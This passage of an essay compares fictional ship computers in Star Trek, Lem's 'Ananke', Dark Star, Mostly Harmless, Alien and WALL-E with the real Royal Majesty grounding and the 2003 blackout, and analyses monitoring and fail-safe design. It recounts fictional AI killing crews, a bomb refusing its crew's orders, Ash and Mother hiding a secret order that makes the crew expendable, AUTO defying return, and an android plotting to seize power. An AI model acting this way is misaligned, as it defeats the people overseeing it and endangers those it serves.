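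Kirk's argument works only if M-5 listens to him and believes what he says about the deaths. M-5 must also have a rule against murder that applies to itself and matters more to it than survival, and it must be able to carry out the penalty on itself. Most computers wouldn't meet all these conditions. M-5 does because, as TrekToday's *The Ultimate Computer* explains, it shares Daystrom's ethical beliefs, including his belief about the penalty for murder.

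Kirk therefore needs to know whose values M-5 has. Memory Alpha describes a computer game, *Starfleet Academy*, in which the Klingons, a warrior people, build their own M-5 with Klingon values. The player can talk it into destroying itself by pointing out that it would make warriors obsolete and deny them an honourable death in battle. The original M-5 was meant to keep people out of danger, so the same argument would presumably have given it a reason to keep running.

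Daystrom also told M-5 that it was committing murder, but failed to persuade it. Kirk may have succeeded with the same argument because he kept to the point. Atkinson wonders why nobody tried talking to M-5 before it attacked the fleet. M-5 had already killed Harper by then, so Kirk could have confronted it with his death, and an earlier attempt might have saved hundreds of people.

Kirk does not rely on argument alone either. In both episodes his argument leaves the machine vulnerable, and the crew then has to deal with it. In TrekCore's account, M-5 tries to kill itself by leaving the ship defenceless, and Spock and Scott finish disconnecting it at the last moment. When Kirk confronts Nomad, he has Scott bring antigravity units, and his argument confuses the machine long enough for the crew to get it off the ship.

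A true paradox is even less likely to stop a computer. Suppose someone persuades it that a statement *P* is both true and false. In ordinary logic, if *P* is true, then "*P* or *Q*" is also true for any statement *Q*. But *P* is also false, so *Q* must be true. The computer can now prove anything, including both that it should shut down and that it should keep firing.

The computer might instead keep trying to decide whether *P* is true without ever reaching an answer. Programmers can handle this by making it drop the question after a set time. Even without a limit, only the program working on the puzzle would get stuck. The programs that aim the torpedoes could keep running, unless the whole ship was designed to wait for the answer.

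In *Mind Matters*, his later non-fiction book about artificial intelligence, Hogan discussed contradictions. According to Van Cleave (1998), he paraphrased Minsky as saying that we probably have to let machines use inconsistent or defective logic if we want them to be smart. People hold inconsistent beliefs and still function, and a computer that learns from them would need to do the same. The machine that burned out in "Escape!" would be poorly designed by this standard.

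The ending of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* is easier to believe in this respect. Spartacus changes course because it learns that the obstacles in its way are other minds, not because it loses an argument. New information can change what a computer does without breaking its logic, but this information only matters if the computer cares about other minds, and the testers had no guarantee that Spartacus would. Hector's concern for his dog was encouraging, but no one had tested Hector by cutting off his power.

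Designers would have good reason not to build a computer that someone could talk into shutting down. An enemy captain could do the same in battle, and someone who can persuade the computer to stop may also be able to persuade it to open the airlocks. Kirk would have been safer with a switch that worked whether or not M-5 agreed.

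## A computer taught by an anxious man: Lem's "Ananke"

M-5 shares its inventor's values because Daystrom copied his own memory patterns into it. In "Ananke" (1971), a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a retired officer who trains a ship's computer unintentionally passes on a habit that destroys the ship.

"Ananke" is the tenth story about Pirx, a space pilot who starts the series as a clumsy cadet and is by now an experienced commander. It appeared in English in 1982 in *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, which Louis Iribarne translated with help from Magdalena Majcherczyk.

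### The crash of the *Ariel*

Pirx is on Mars when the *Ariel*, the first of a new class of giant freighters, comes in to land under the control of its computer. He watches it crash, killing its crew. Pirx joins the committee investigating the accident, which has to work quickly because two sister ships are already on their way and may well crash too if they have the same fault.

Recordings of the descent show that the landing was sound until the computer aborted it. The investigators suspect the hardware, which is natural with a new type of ship. A broken part would also be the most welcome explanation, since the same part may work in the next ship.

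But the computer had been requesting more and more data as the ship came down. A bad sensor could explain some of this, because a computer may repeat a request when an instrument returns nonsense. The *Ariel*'s computer, however, was processing a great many things that hardly mattered to the landing. They overloaded it, and it aborted a descent that it only had to continue. The overload explains how the computer failed, but not why it requested so much data.

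### Pirx's solution

Pirx finds the reason by thinking about people. As Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* recounts, a retired commander named Cornelius had been testing and "training" the new software. Pirx once served under him and remembers a perfectionist who tormented his subordinates over insignificant details. Cornelius had to stop flying when it emerged that he had an obsessive-compulsive personality, a lasting pattern of rigidity and excessive care. The Polish name for this condition comes from the Greek word for necessity, *ananke*, which is also the story's title.

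His employers thought the same meticulousness would make him a good trainer. This is the worst decision in the story, though an understandable one, because the habit of checking everything three times, which wears out a captain's crew, helps a tester find mistakes that others miss. But the computers he trained were going to land ships, so his employers were unknowingly putting back in the cockpit the same habit they had removed Cornelius for.

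Pirx signs as a member of the committee and sends Cornelius the message "Thou Art the Man". This is the title of a detective story by Edgar Allan Poe, which Pirx knows Cornelius has read. In Poe's story, the narrator suspects a respected citizen of murder. He rigs the victim's corpse to sit up out of a crate and seem to speak those words, and the murderer confesses and drops dead. Cornelius also accepts responsibility, then shoots himself.

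His confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cornelius can only infer that his training caused the crash, whereas Poe's murderer knows what he has done. A man who worries about every detail might well blame himself too readily. The committee could have checked independently by running the same simulated descent at full speed on two identical computers, one trained by Cornelius and one by somebody else. If only the one Cornelius trained fell behind, Pirx would have much better support for his theory.

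With two ships approaching, though, Pirx had a good reason to act before he had proof. Treating the sister ships' computers as unsafe for a few days would do little harm, even if he was wrong. The wording of his message is harder to defend. Cornelius hadn't knowingly killed anyone, and he hadn't appointed himself. A plain question about how he trained the computers might have brought the same answer without casting him as a murderer.

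### How a computer could learn to worry

In Lem's novel *Eden* (1958), a rocket also crashes because of a mistake in its calculations. Ziemian (2025) explains in *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* that somebody had fed the wrong data into the automaton that calculated the course, and that the automaton itself could not err. In "Ananke", published thirteen years later, people again cause the crash, but correcting the data wouldn't help because the fault is in how the computer works.

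This kind of fault makes most sense in a computer that learns. When a programmer writes down each step, a colleague can read the program and ask why it checks the same valve four times. A trainer instead sets tasks, approves some responses and corrects others, and the machine adjusts until he is satisfied. If Cornelius marks down every answer given without a second look, the computer will learn to check everything again, even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so.

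Lem had thought about such machines for years. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), his long essay on the future of technology, he argued that a device that works "more or less" well would, at least at first, model a mind better than one that decides strictly by logic what is true. According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, he considered Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons a good candidate. These ancestors of today's neural networks learned from corrected examples.

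An earlier Pirx story, "Terminus", has a robot that survived a fatal accident aboard a ship and now sometimes behaves as if the dead crew possessed it. Ziemian, who calls his research amateur, wonders whether the crew's souls passed into the robot by something like machine learning. The computer's behaviour in "Ananke" can be explained without souls. It picks up Cornelius's habits but not his anxiety, much as a language model may absorb habits from the text it learns from. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1982 notice of the English collection, described the computer as having gone "neurotically haywire". That is a fair description of its behaviour, but the computer could check as much as Cornelius does without sharing his fear of missing something.

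### When checking takes too long

The habit can look harmless in training and still cause a crash, as in this invented example. Suppose a landing computer can process 1,000 readings a second, and steering the ship takes 800 of them. The computer uses the rest to double-check anything that looks odd. A real landing on Mars, with its dust and gusts, produces three times as many oddities as the simulator. One trainer has taught the computer to make a few extra checks, and an anxious trainer has taught it to make three times as many.

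| Trainer and setting | Steering | Extra checks | Total per second | Backlog after 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, simulator | 800 | 50 | 850 | none |
| Relaxed, Mars | 800 | 150 | 950 | none |
| Anxious, simulator | 800 | 150 | 950 | none |
| Anxious, Mars | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 10,000 readings |

In the simulator, the anxious trainer's computer keeps up with the work and catches more errors than the other one, so an examiner would probably give it the higher mark. On Mars, it gets 1,250 readings a second but can process only 1,000.

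After 40 seconds, 50,000 readings have come in and the computer has processed 40,000. If it takes them in order, the latest one it has processed arrived at second 32, so it is steering by information eight seconds old. A ship descending at 50 metres a second is then 400 metres lower than its computer calculates. The readings are accurate and the computer has processed them correctly, but too late. In Culture.pl's account, the *Ariel*'s computer was much more overloaded, with tasks that exceeded its capacity many times over.

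The backlog grows faster still if the delay itself causes more checking, as it might in a computer trained to check again whenever its figures disagree. Suppose that each second it orders one extra check for every 20 readings still waiting. If *B* is the backlog, it then grows by 250 + 0.05*B* readings a second, and after *t* seconds

*B* = 5,000(e^(0.05*t*) − 1).

After 40 seconds the backlog is about 32,000 readings instead of 10,000. The computer has fallen behind because it checks too much, and it responds by checking more.

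Engineers already knew a related fault called "hunting", in which a mechanism that should correct its own errors swings further and further to either side until it breaks. Delay is a common cause, because a correction for a tilt that has already ended creates a new tilt. Ziemian describes how Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, took an interest in hunting. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any human illness resembled it, and he suggested intention tremor, in which a patient's hand shakes when he reaches for something. Lem had studied medicine and was strongly interested in cybernetics, so he may well have liked the idea that a man and a machine could have the same fault.

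Lem had also written a comic version of the overload in a story from *The Cyberiad* (1965). Two inventors defeat a robber by building him a demon that supplies information but can't tell what is important from what isn't, and the robber ends up buried under useless messages. The *Ariel*'s computer has the same difficulty, since more data helps it only if it can also decide what to ignore.

### Why an inspection would pass the whole series

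HAL and M-5 both turn on their crews, but the *Ariel*'s computer tries to land safely the whole time. Nobody has given it a secret order. Its circuits work and its training results were excellent, so an inspector who checked both would find no fault.

The same inspector would pass the sister ships, since they would meet his standards. Computers with the same training would share the flaw, so replacing one with a spare from the same series, or having several vote, would not prevent this common-mode failure.

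A better test would run the computer at full speed with more data than anyone expected it to get, and measure how old its information was when it acted. The examiner would have to count a needless check as a mistake, so Cornelius would have been a poor choice to design the test. Counting checks this way goes against the instincts of most people who work in safety, because a missed fault is easy to blame on someone, while a wasted second usually does no harm.

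Designers can also rank a computer's jobs so that it drops the least important ones when it runs short of time. The computer of Apollo 11's lunar module did this in July 1969, two years before Lem's story appeared. During the descent to the Moon, signals from a radar that wasn't needed for the landing took up too much of the computer's time. The computer raised an alarm, dropped the less urgent work and kept steering. Jack Garman, who later wrote about the Shuttle's failed computer start, was among those on the ground who knew that the landing could continue. But a ranking might not have saved the *Ariel*, because Cornelius could have taught its computer that every check was urgent.

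### What critics have made of the story

Kirkus Reviews disliked "Ananke", calling it a "talky, motionless analysis" and grouping it with the book's other long story as pedantic reflection on artificial intelligence rather than fiction. The complaint is partly fair, since the crash comes early and most of the story after it is people trying to explain it. But the slow pace suits a story about investigators looking for a fault in a computer that seems to be in good order. A chase or a battle with the computer would have suggested that it was an enemy.

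The critic Dave Langford wrote in a 1983 review of the same collection for the magazine *White Dwarf* that a perfect thinking machine is "never perfect because it's been built by fallible us". This is true of most of the computers in these stories. "Ananke" makes a narrower point, since the people who built the *Ariel*'s computer may have done their work well, and a man whose job was to remove errors introduced the error afterwards.

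Scholars have paid more attention to the story's gloomy view of Mars. Kukulak (2023), in *Two Faces of Mars*, traces its pessimism to a short period of doubt about human spaceflight and to the early findings of the Mariner probes. Ziemian reports Kukulak's conclusion that this picture of Mars was outdated almost at once, because Mariner 9 reached the planet in the year the story appeared. The story's explanation of the crash has aged much better, because it depends on how people train a computer and hardly at all on the planet. In an article on utopias in Lem's work, Kukulak (2014) counts the world of the Pirx stories among Lem's "broken utopias".

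Lem's changing view of computers may also have contributed to the pessimism. In December 1971 he wrote a new preface to his 1957 book *Dialogues*, which had shown great faith in cybernetics. According to Ziemian, he said in it that the computer had not become man's equal partner but had proved indispensable in many places. Ziemian warns against reading this only as disappointment, since Lem also credited cybernetics with achievements. The freighters in "Ananke" likewise rely on a computer that can't be trusted to land them.

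In "The Inquest", an earlier story in the series, hesitation saves the ship. Pirx commands a crew of humans and androids, and an android's careful plan to seize power fails only because Pirx can't decide what to do. The *Ariel*'s computer, by contrast, destroys its ship by seeking more data when it should act on what it has. The outcomes differ partly because of timing. The android had planned for a captain who would act, so Pirx's inaction upset the plan, but a ship that is landing keeps falling while its computer delays.

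## Ships that cannot report their own damage, in fiction and at sea

The freighter in "Ananke" crashes because its computer requests too many readings. In John Carpenter's comedy film *Dark Star* (1974), the ship is so dilapidated that the crew pay little attention to another fault.

The *Dark Star* destroys unstable planets that might endanger future colonists. It has been away for twenty years in Earth time, but only three for the crew. The ship leaks radiation, its lifts move at random, and an explosion in a storage room destroyed all the toilet paper. The commander, Powell, died when a faulty seat electrocuted him. The crew keep him frozen, and Lieutenant Doolittle has reluctantly taken over.

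### False orders to a bomb

The ship's bombs can talk and think. During a storm in space, a burst of electromagnetic energy damages part of the communications equipment, and Bomb #20 receives an order to leave the bomb bay, though nobody gave one. The ship's computer explains the mistake, and the bomb goes back inside. Later the alien gets loose and sets off the bomb's circuits. The computer persuades the bomb to go back inside a second time, but the bomb warns that this is the last time.

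The computer detects the false orders, but the information doesn't reach anyone who will act on it. Talby, who spends all his time in the observation dome, sees signs of a malfunction but can't locate it. Doolittle tells him not to worry, because they will find out what it is when it goes bad. Carpenter and O'Bannon also filmed a long scene in which the crew sleep through the computer's voice. The distributor found it boring and wanted it cut.

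Talby eventually traces the fault to a laser and tries to repair it while the others prepare to bomb a planet. An accident with the laser cripples the computer and jams the bomb's release. The countdown is already running, so Bomb #20 is about to explode while still attached to the ship. This time, the computer can't persuade it to stop the countdown.

The crew order the bomb to stop, and it refuses. Doolittle consults Powell, who can still speak a little, and Powell advises him to teach the bomb phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear to a mind. Doolittle goes outside in a spacesuit and asks the bomb how it knows that anything exists besides itself. The bomb relies on its senses, but Doolittle points out that it can't prove its senses are accurate, so it can't be sure that anyone ordered it to explode. With seconds left, the bomb suspends the countdown to think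 about this.

Doolittle's argument that the bomb should doubt what it hears is better than it sounds, because the bomb has already received two false orders and couldn't tell either from a real one. But the latest order is real, and the crew who gave it now want to take it back. The bomb also doubts every later order, so when Pinback, another of the crew, tries to give it new instructions, it dismisses him as false data. It decides it can be sure only of its own existence and its purpose, which is to explode, and it does. Kirk could defeat M-5 because M-5 believed what he told it about the deaths, whereas the crew have no way to influence a bomb that no longer believes anything it hears.

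The bomb needed an independent check on whether it was still attached to the ship. A contact in the clamp could have kept the detonator disconnected until the bomb had fallen clear, and would have worked even with the laser, the computer and the crew all out of action.

### The meteorite in *Mostly Harmless*

Douglas Adams's novel *Mostly Harmless* (1992), the fifth in his *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* series, begins with a damaged ship whose computer has not detected the damage. The ship's crew, aliens called Grebulons, are asleep. A minor program gets the wrong response from something it checks every ten years or so. It has no record of what the thing is and can't find the table that would identify it. It passes the problem up to another program, and so on to the top, but every level has lost its own table and its instructions for coping with lost instructions.

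The obvious repair is to install the spare copy of the ship's central module. The designers kept the spare in a shielded room guarded by robots, with no connection to the original, so that a fault in one couldn't spread to the other. But a meteorite has made a hole in the ship and destroyed the equipment for detecting meteorite strikes. After checking that the request is genuine, the robots carry the spare out of the room and fall through the hole into space.

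The sensors can't detect the hole, and the faulty programs that should report sensor faults keep reporting that the sensors are fine. The ship's computer can infer that there is a hole only because the robots must have fallen out of something. It also keeps blacking out, which it discovers only because the stars seem to jump.

The crew are no help in checking the ship when they wake, because the meteorite has also damaged their minds. The designers had stored the crew's memories in the central module for safe keeping, without the protection against a common-mode failure that they gave the spare module.

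The Canadian television series *The Starlost* (1973) is set on a similar but much larger ship. An accident has sent the colony ship off course, and many of the descendants of its first passengers don't know that they live on a ship. Three young people find a computer that answers questions, but it is damaged too and can give them only part of the story.

### What silence is worth

A monitor can report damage only if it survives the damage. If it doesn't, the crew hear nothing, just as they would on a healthy ship.

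How much comfort they should take from hearing nothing depends on how often the monitor and the ship fail together. Let *h* be the chance that a meteorite hits the ship on a voyage, *d* the chance that a hit destroys the detector, and *m* the chance that a working detector misses a hit. The chance of a hit with no alarm is then

*h*[*d* + (1 − *d*)*m*].

Suppose that one voyage in 1,000 has a hit and that a working detector misses one hit in 1,000. If no hit ever destroys the detector, a hit goes unreported on one voyage in a million. If one hit in 100 destroys it, that rises to about 11 voyages in a million. Even a detector that caught every hit it survived would eliminate only about one of those 11 unreported hits. Moving the detector, or adding another at the far end of the ship, would prevent many more of them from going unreported.

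The same numbers make Adams's meteorite less of a coincidence than it seems. Very few meteorites would hit the detector, but those that did would account for about nine in ten unreported strikes. If every strike destroyed the detector, it would be useless, because the crew could learn nothing from its silence.

### The *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. A GPS receiver sent the ship's position to an autopilot that followed a programmed track. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna worked loose about 52 minutes after departure. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for the rest of the voyage.

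The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed since then. This estimate ignored wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest by about half a nautical mile an hour on average, and the autopilot no longer corrected for them.

The receiver gave a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and displayed the letters SOL and DR, which meant that it had lost the satellite solution and switched to dead reckoning. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch probably couldn't hear it, and the letters were very small. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected anything to it.

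The receiver marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's software didn't check for the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signals to send blank or unchanging positions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected other equipment to check for the mark. The NTSB found that the industry standard had no agreed way to indicate dead reckoning, but concluded that STN Atlas should still have programmed the autopilot to read the mark.

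As a further check, the autopilot made its own estimate of the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. The comparison was useful only while the satellites were available. Without them, both estimates were based on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed.

The officers had come to rely on that alarm, because earlier losses of the satellite signal had usually set it off. They also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the figures from the GPS receiver. The chart therefore agreed with the autopilot's map, but this did not confirm that the position was right.

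By the evening of 10 June the ship was many miles west of its track, and the people on the bridge began to see things that didn't fit.

| Time | What happened | Response on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target appeared where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | He took it for that buoy, though glare kept him from confirming it by eye. It was probably another buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes |
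| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing more |
| 21:45 | The captain asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy | He said yes, although he hadn't, because the GPS showed the ship on track |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
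| 22:25 | The ship ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island | The captain had the instruments checked and found the GPS position at least 15 miles wrong |

The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the ship was stuck for almost a day before five tugs pulled it free. The damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land. It gave the correct position at the sandbank, and investigators found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them only about a mile apart. His recollection is hard to accept because, if the ship had drifted steadily, it would already have been some 14 miles off by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking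 the two systems.

The investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to respond to the evidence that evening, the cruise line's training, and the design of the bridge system. They called the fault a "silent" failure, a fair description from the officers' point of view, but the receiver had detected the fault and given a brief warning.

### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

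On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped at 14:14. The operators received no new alarms after that and didn't know anything was wrong. IT World Canada reported that the main server running the software failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. The backup had taken over the alarm program in its stalled state, so switching to it did not restore the alarms.

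Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and failed, the first at 15:05. According to The Register (2004), the operators trusted their screens so much that they discounted phone calls warning of worsening conditions. They began to suspect the alarm system only after about an hour and a half, around when the control room's own lights flickered at 15:42. Soon after 16:00 the failures spread out of control, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

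In *Mostly Harmless*, a meteorite damages the ship and also destroys the instrument that would have detected the damage. In the 2003 blackout, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped 51 minutes before the first power line failed from contact with a tree. Engineers later traced the software failure to a separate cause, a race condition, in which two parts of a program try to change the same data at once. The operators had no indication that the alarm had stopped.

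The server failures automatically alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff, who worked on the servers but didn't tell the operators that their alarms were out. As with Talby's report to Doolittle, the warning was real but didn't reach the people who could use it. The regional grid operator, which should have provided an independent check, had trouble with its own analysis software. According to IT World Canada, an engineer there switched off the software's automatic trigger to run a check by hand, then went to lunch and forgot to switch it back on.

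The official investigators didn't treat the software as the underlying cause. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* faults FirstEnergy for having no procedures to keep its operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. Any program may stop, and a company can plan for that even if it can't predict the fault.

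### Making silence an alarm

Engineers can have a system send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, while it is working. A separate timer restarts each time the signal arrives and raises an alarm if it runs out. The timer needs its own power supply and clock, or it may stop along with the system it monitors.

Frequent checks help because people find out sooner that a system has failed. Suppose an alarm system stops once a year, at a random moment, and people repair it as soon as they notice. If they test it once a month, it will be out of action for about 15 days on average before they find out, which is 4 per cent of the year. With daily tests, the figure is about 0.14 per cent. With a signal every minute, it is around one part in a million.

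The signal also has to show that the function people rely on is working. FirstEnergy's main server ran for 27 minutes after the alarm program had stopped, so a signal showing only that the server was running would have reassured everyone. A better signal would be a test alarm that passes through the whole system every minute and keeps a lamp green on the control-room wall. With it, the operators could have known by about 14:16 that they had no alarms, well before they lost a line. On the *Royal Majesty*, positions kept arriving throughout, so the crew needed a signal confirming a satellite fix.

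False alarms are the main drawback, because signals sometimes get lost. If a system sends a signal every ten seconds and one in 1,000 is lost, a timer that reacts to every missing signal will give about nine false alarms a day. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, it will give about one every 300 years, provided the losses are independent.

The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver had a history of losing its satellite signal for a few minutes at a time, which the crew called "chopping". An alarm set to sound after 30 seconds without a signal would have gone off each time, and the officers might soon have learned to ignore it. With a ten-minute limit, it would have stayed quiet through most of these interruptions, and the ship would have drifted only about 150 metres off course before the alarm sounded.

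### Circuits that trip when cut

Many burglar alarms send a small current around a loop of wire and ring when the current stops, so cutting the wire sets off the alarm instead of disabling it. A similar loop running through the hull would have suited the Grebulon ship, provided the bell was away from the damage, since a meteorite could hardly make a large hole without breaking the wire.

The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver closed a switch to sound the external alarm when it lost the satellites, so a broken or missing wire left the alarm silent. If the alarm had instead needed a steady current from the receiver to stay quiet, leaving it unconnected would have made it sound as soon as somebody switched on its power, and the installer would have discovered the omission in the shipyard. This design would have helped less in Ohio, where the alarm failed because of a software fault rather than a broken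 wire.

These circuits give a false alarm whenever a connector corrodes or the power dips. If a loop has 50 joints and each works loose once in 50 years on average, the loop will give about one false alarm a year. That rate is tolerable for a hull, but a large ship might have hundreds of loops.

Designers must also decide what a device should do when its circuit breaks. A broken circuit should make an alarm ring but leave a bomb unarmed. If the clamp on the *Dark Star* armed the bomb whenever its circuit broke, a loose wire could destroy the ship. Arming should require a positive signal that the bomb has left the ship, such as one from a contact that closes only when the clamp is open.

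### A second sensor

Another remedy is to fit a second sensor with its own power and wiring, preferably one that works on a different principle. *Royal Majesty* already had a second sensor, a Loran-C receiver, but the autopilot could use only one position source at a time and couldn't compare the two. The NTSB recommended that future systems compare the sources and alert the crew when they differ.

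Choosing how large a difference should set off the alarm is difficult. Near Bermuda, officers expected the Loran-C and GPS positions to be up to a mile apart even when both systems were working, so the autopilot's limit of 200 metres would have caused constant false alarms. A limit of two miles would have avoided most of them. With the error growing by half a mile an hour, the ship would have exceeded that limit after about four hours, more than a day before it ran aground.

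With two sensors, the designer can also choose whether one is enough to sound the alarm. Suppose each misses one danger in 100 and gives a false alarm on one day in 100, independently of the other.

| Rule | Dangers missed | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Alarm if either sensor detects danger | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Alarm only if both detect danger | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |

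Sounding an alarm only when both sensors detect danger causes the fewest false alarms, but one dead sensor is then enough to leave real damage unreported. Ships and control rooms that must not miss a danger have to accept more false alarms or add a third sensor and sound the alarm when at least two detect danger.

The *Royal Majesty* also had an echo sounder, which measured the depth of water under the keel. Its alarm normally sounded at 3 metres. In harbour, where it would have sounded continuously, officers set it to 0, and on this voyage nobody set it back. Set to 3 metres, the alarm might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground. The crew had silenced it for a good reason, so a better design would have restored the limit automatically once the ship reached open water.

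In Ohio, the neighbours who telephoned had their own instruments and a separate line into the control room, so they were in effect a second sensor. They gave the operators correct information, and no new equipment could have helped unless the operators were ready to believe it. If a rule had required the operators to test the alarm system after any outside report of trouble, each mistaken call would have taken a few minutes of their time.

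### How accurate is the joke?

Adams describes this kind of fault closely. The programs on the Grebulon ship that keep reporting healthy sensors resemble the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm, which did not sound because it used the same inputs as the estimate it was checking. On both ships, and at FirstEnergy, physical effects revealed the problem after the instruments had failed to. The Grebulon ship's computer detects the hole when its robots fall out, the cruise ship's captain felt his ship lurch, and FirstEnergy's operators saw their lights flicker.

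In *Mostly Harmless*, Douglas Adams exaggerates mainly by having one meteorite both endanger the ship and disable the equipment that should have reported the damage. In the real cases, the danger and the damage to the monitoring had separate causes, and people had many more chances to notice. *Dark Star* is more realistic in this second respect, since its crew could have asked about the malfunction long before the bomb began its last countdown.

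The least realistic part of Adams's version may be how sensibly the damaged computer behaves once the robots have gone. It can't see a hole, and its own programs report that the sensors are working, but it acts on the evidence and seals the bulkheads around the place where the robots disappeared. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, kept trusting the map despite reports of strange lights and white water.

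## Secret orders: Alien, WALL-E and Moon

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* and their employer both wanted the ship to reach Boston. In Ridley Scott's film *Alien* (1979), a ship's owners want something its crew would never agree to, so they give machines secret orders. Companies do much the same in Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* (2008) and Duncan Jones's *Moon* (2009), but the machines respond very differently when somebody discovers the secret.

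### Mother and Special Order 937

The *Nostromo* is hauling ore to Earth with a crew of seven. The ship belongs to a corporation they call the Company, which, as the BFI notes, holds them under a binding contract. The computer, Mother, guides the ship while they sleep. According to h2g2's *Computers In Science Fiction*, only the captain can question it. He has to go to a separate room, type his question and read the answer on a screen.

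Mother wakes the crew far from home because it has picked up a signal from a nearby planet. Parker, an engineer, objects that they are a commercial ship and not a rescue team. In the exchange StudioBinder describes, the science officer, Ash, answers that their contracts require them to investigate. This is true, and it also gives the Company cover, because nobody asks whether the ship changed course for another reason.

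Ash then makes a series of decisions that look like bad judgement. Ripley, the third in command, partly decodes the signal, thinks it may be a warning and wants to go after the landing party, but Ash objects. Kinolime's *Alien (1979) Analysis* calls this the first hint that his motives may differ from the crew's, and notes that the screenplay makes it much clearer than the film. The party returns with a creature clamped to the face of one man, Kane. Ripley refuses to let them in because of the quarantine rules, but Ash opens the door. A second creature later bursts out of Kane's chest, grows to full size and starts killing the crew.

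Captain Dallas consults Mother before he goes into the air shafts to hunt the alien. According to Shmoop's *Alien Scene 29 Summary*, the screen shows only "UNABLE TO COMPUTE / AVAILABLE DATA INSUFFICIENT". WalterFilm's *ALIEN (Dec 28, 1978) “Revised Final” Draft* quotes another exchange from the script, in which Dallas types "What are my chances?" and Mother replies "Does not compute". Dallas can't tell whether Mother lacks the data or is withholding it. Mother may well lack it, since nobody has fought this animal before.

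Dallas dies in the shafts, which leaves Ripley in command and gives her access to Mother. She asks why Ash has found no way to neutralise the creature. Mother won't explain, and refers her to Special Order 937, which the Company lets only the science officer read, not even the captain. Ripley types an emergency command override, 100375, and Mother shows her the order. The ship must investigate a life form and bring it back for analysis, with everything else secondary and the crew expendable.

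Ash finds Ripley there and soon tries to kill her. Parker knocks Ash's head half off, and the survivors discover that he is a robot. They reconnect the head and ask him about the order. As transcribed in Movie Mistakes' *Alien*, Ash says he thought the order was clear and repeats that "all other priorities are rescinded".

Mother could divert the ship and keep the secret by itself, but it couldn't let Kane aboard against Ripley's orders, at least not without exposing the secret. The Company needed Ash to do that. Dallas says he had flown five times with another science officer, whom the Company replaced with Ash two days before departure. The timing suggests the Company already knew about the signal.

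The secret was also poorly protected, since an officer with the override code could read it. Dallas could presumably have done so at any time, but he had no reason to look for it.

### A countdown that cannot be cancelled

With only three people left, Ripley decides to blow up the *Nostromo* and escape in its shuttle. The creature kills the other two before they can leave, and she sets the charge alone. The self-destruct system's rules are displayed openly on its panel. Typeset in the Future (2014), a site about lettering in science fiction films, reproduces the panel, which states that the ship will explode ten minutes after activation and that the cut-off will not work once five minutes remain. A voice also repeats the deadline.

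On her way to the shuttle, Ripley finds the creature blocking her path and runs back to cancel the countdown. She reaches the panel with less than 30 seconds to spare. She shouts to Mother that she has turned the cooling unit back on, but the countdown continues. She escapes only because the creature has moved by the time she returns.

The time limit may have a physical cause. A contributor to Movie Mistakes infers that the system destroys the ship by shutting off the cooling to its reactor. If so, restarting the cooling would no longer help after a certain point. The limit could also be a deliberate rule to stop a boarding party from cancelling the destruction, since crews scuttle ships to keep them out of enemy hands.

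The announced deadline for cancelling the self-destruct is misleading. To arm the system, Ripley had to insert four bolts one after another, with several steps for each. If reversing each bolt takes 15 seconds, she has to start cancelling a minute before the announced deadline. A better warning would count down to the last moment when someone could start and still finish in time.

Oversight means being able to see what a system is doing, correct it and stop it. In *Alien*, the crew don't learn about Special Order 937 until three of them are dead. Ripley can later follow the ship's self-destruct countdown, but she can't stop it during the last five minutes.

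### AUTO and directive A113

In *WALL-E*, the company Buy n Large has covered Earth in rubbish and moved its customers into space while robots clean up. Its flagship, the *Axiom*, leaves in 2105. As Typeset in the Future's *WALL·E* (2018) explains, the ships are to come home as soon as a probe finds proof that Earth can support life again. But five years later the chief executive, Shelby Forthright, decides the clean-up has failed and sends the autopilots directive A113, ordering them to "take control of everything, and do not return to Earth".

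Nobody told the passengers or, apparently, their later captains about the directive not to return to Earth. Probes kept going there, although the directive had made them pointless. The *Axiom*'s autopilot, AUTO, therefore has a problem when a probe called EVE brings back a living plant 695 years later. AUTO's assistant, GO-4, steals the plant and puts it in an escape pod set to explode. The robot WALL-E saves it, and the captain decides to return to Earth.

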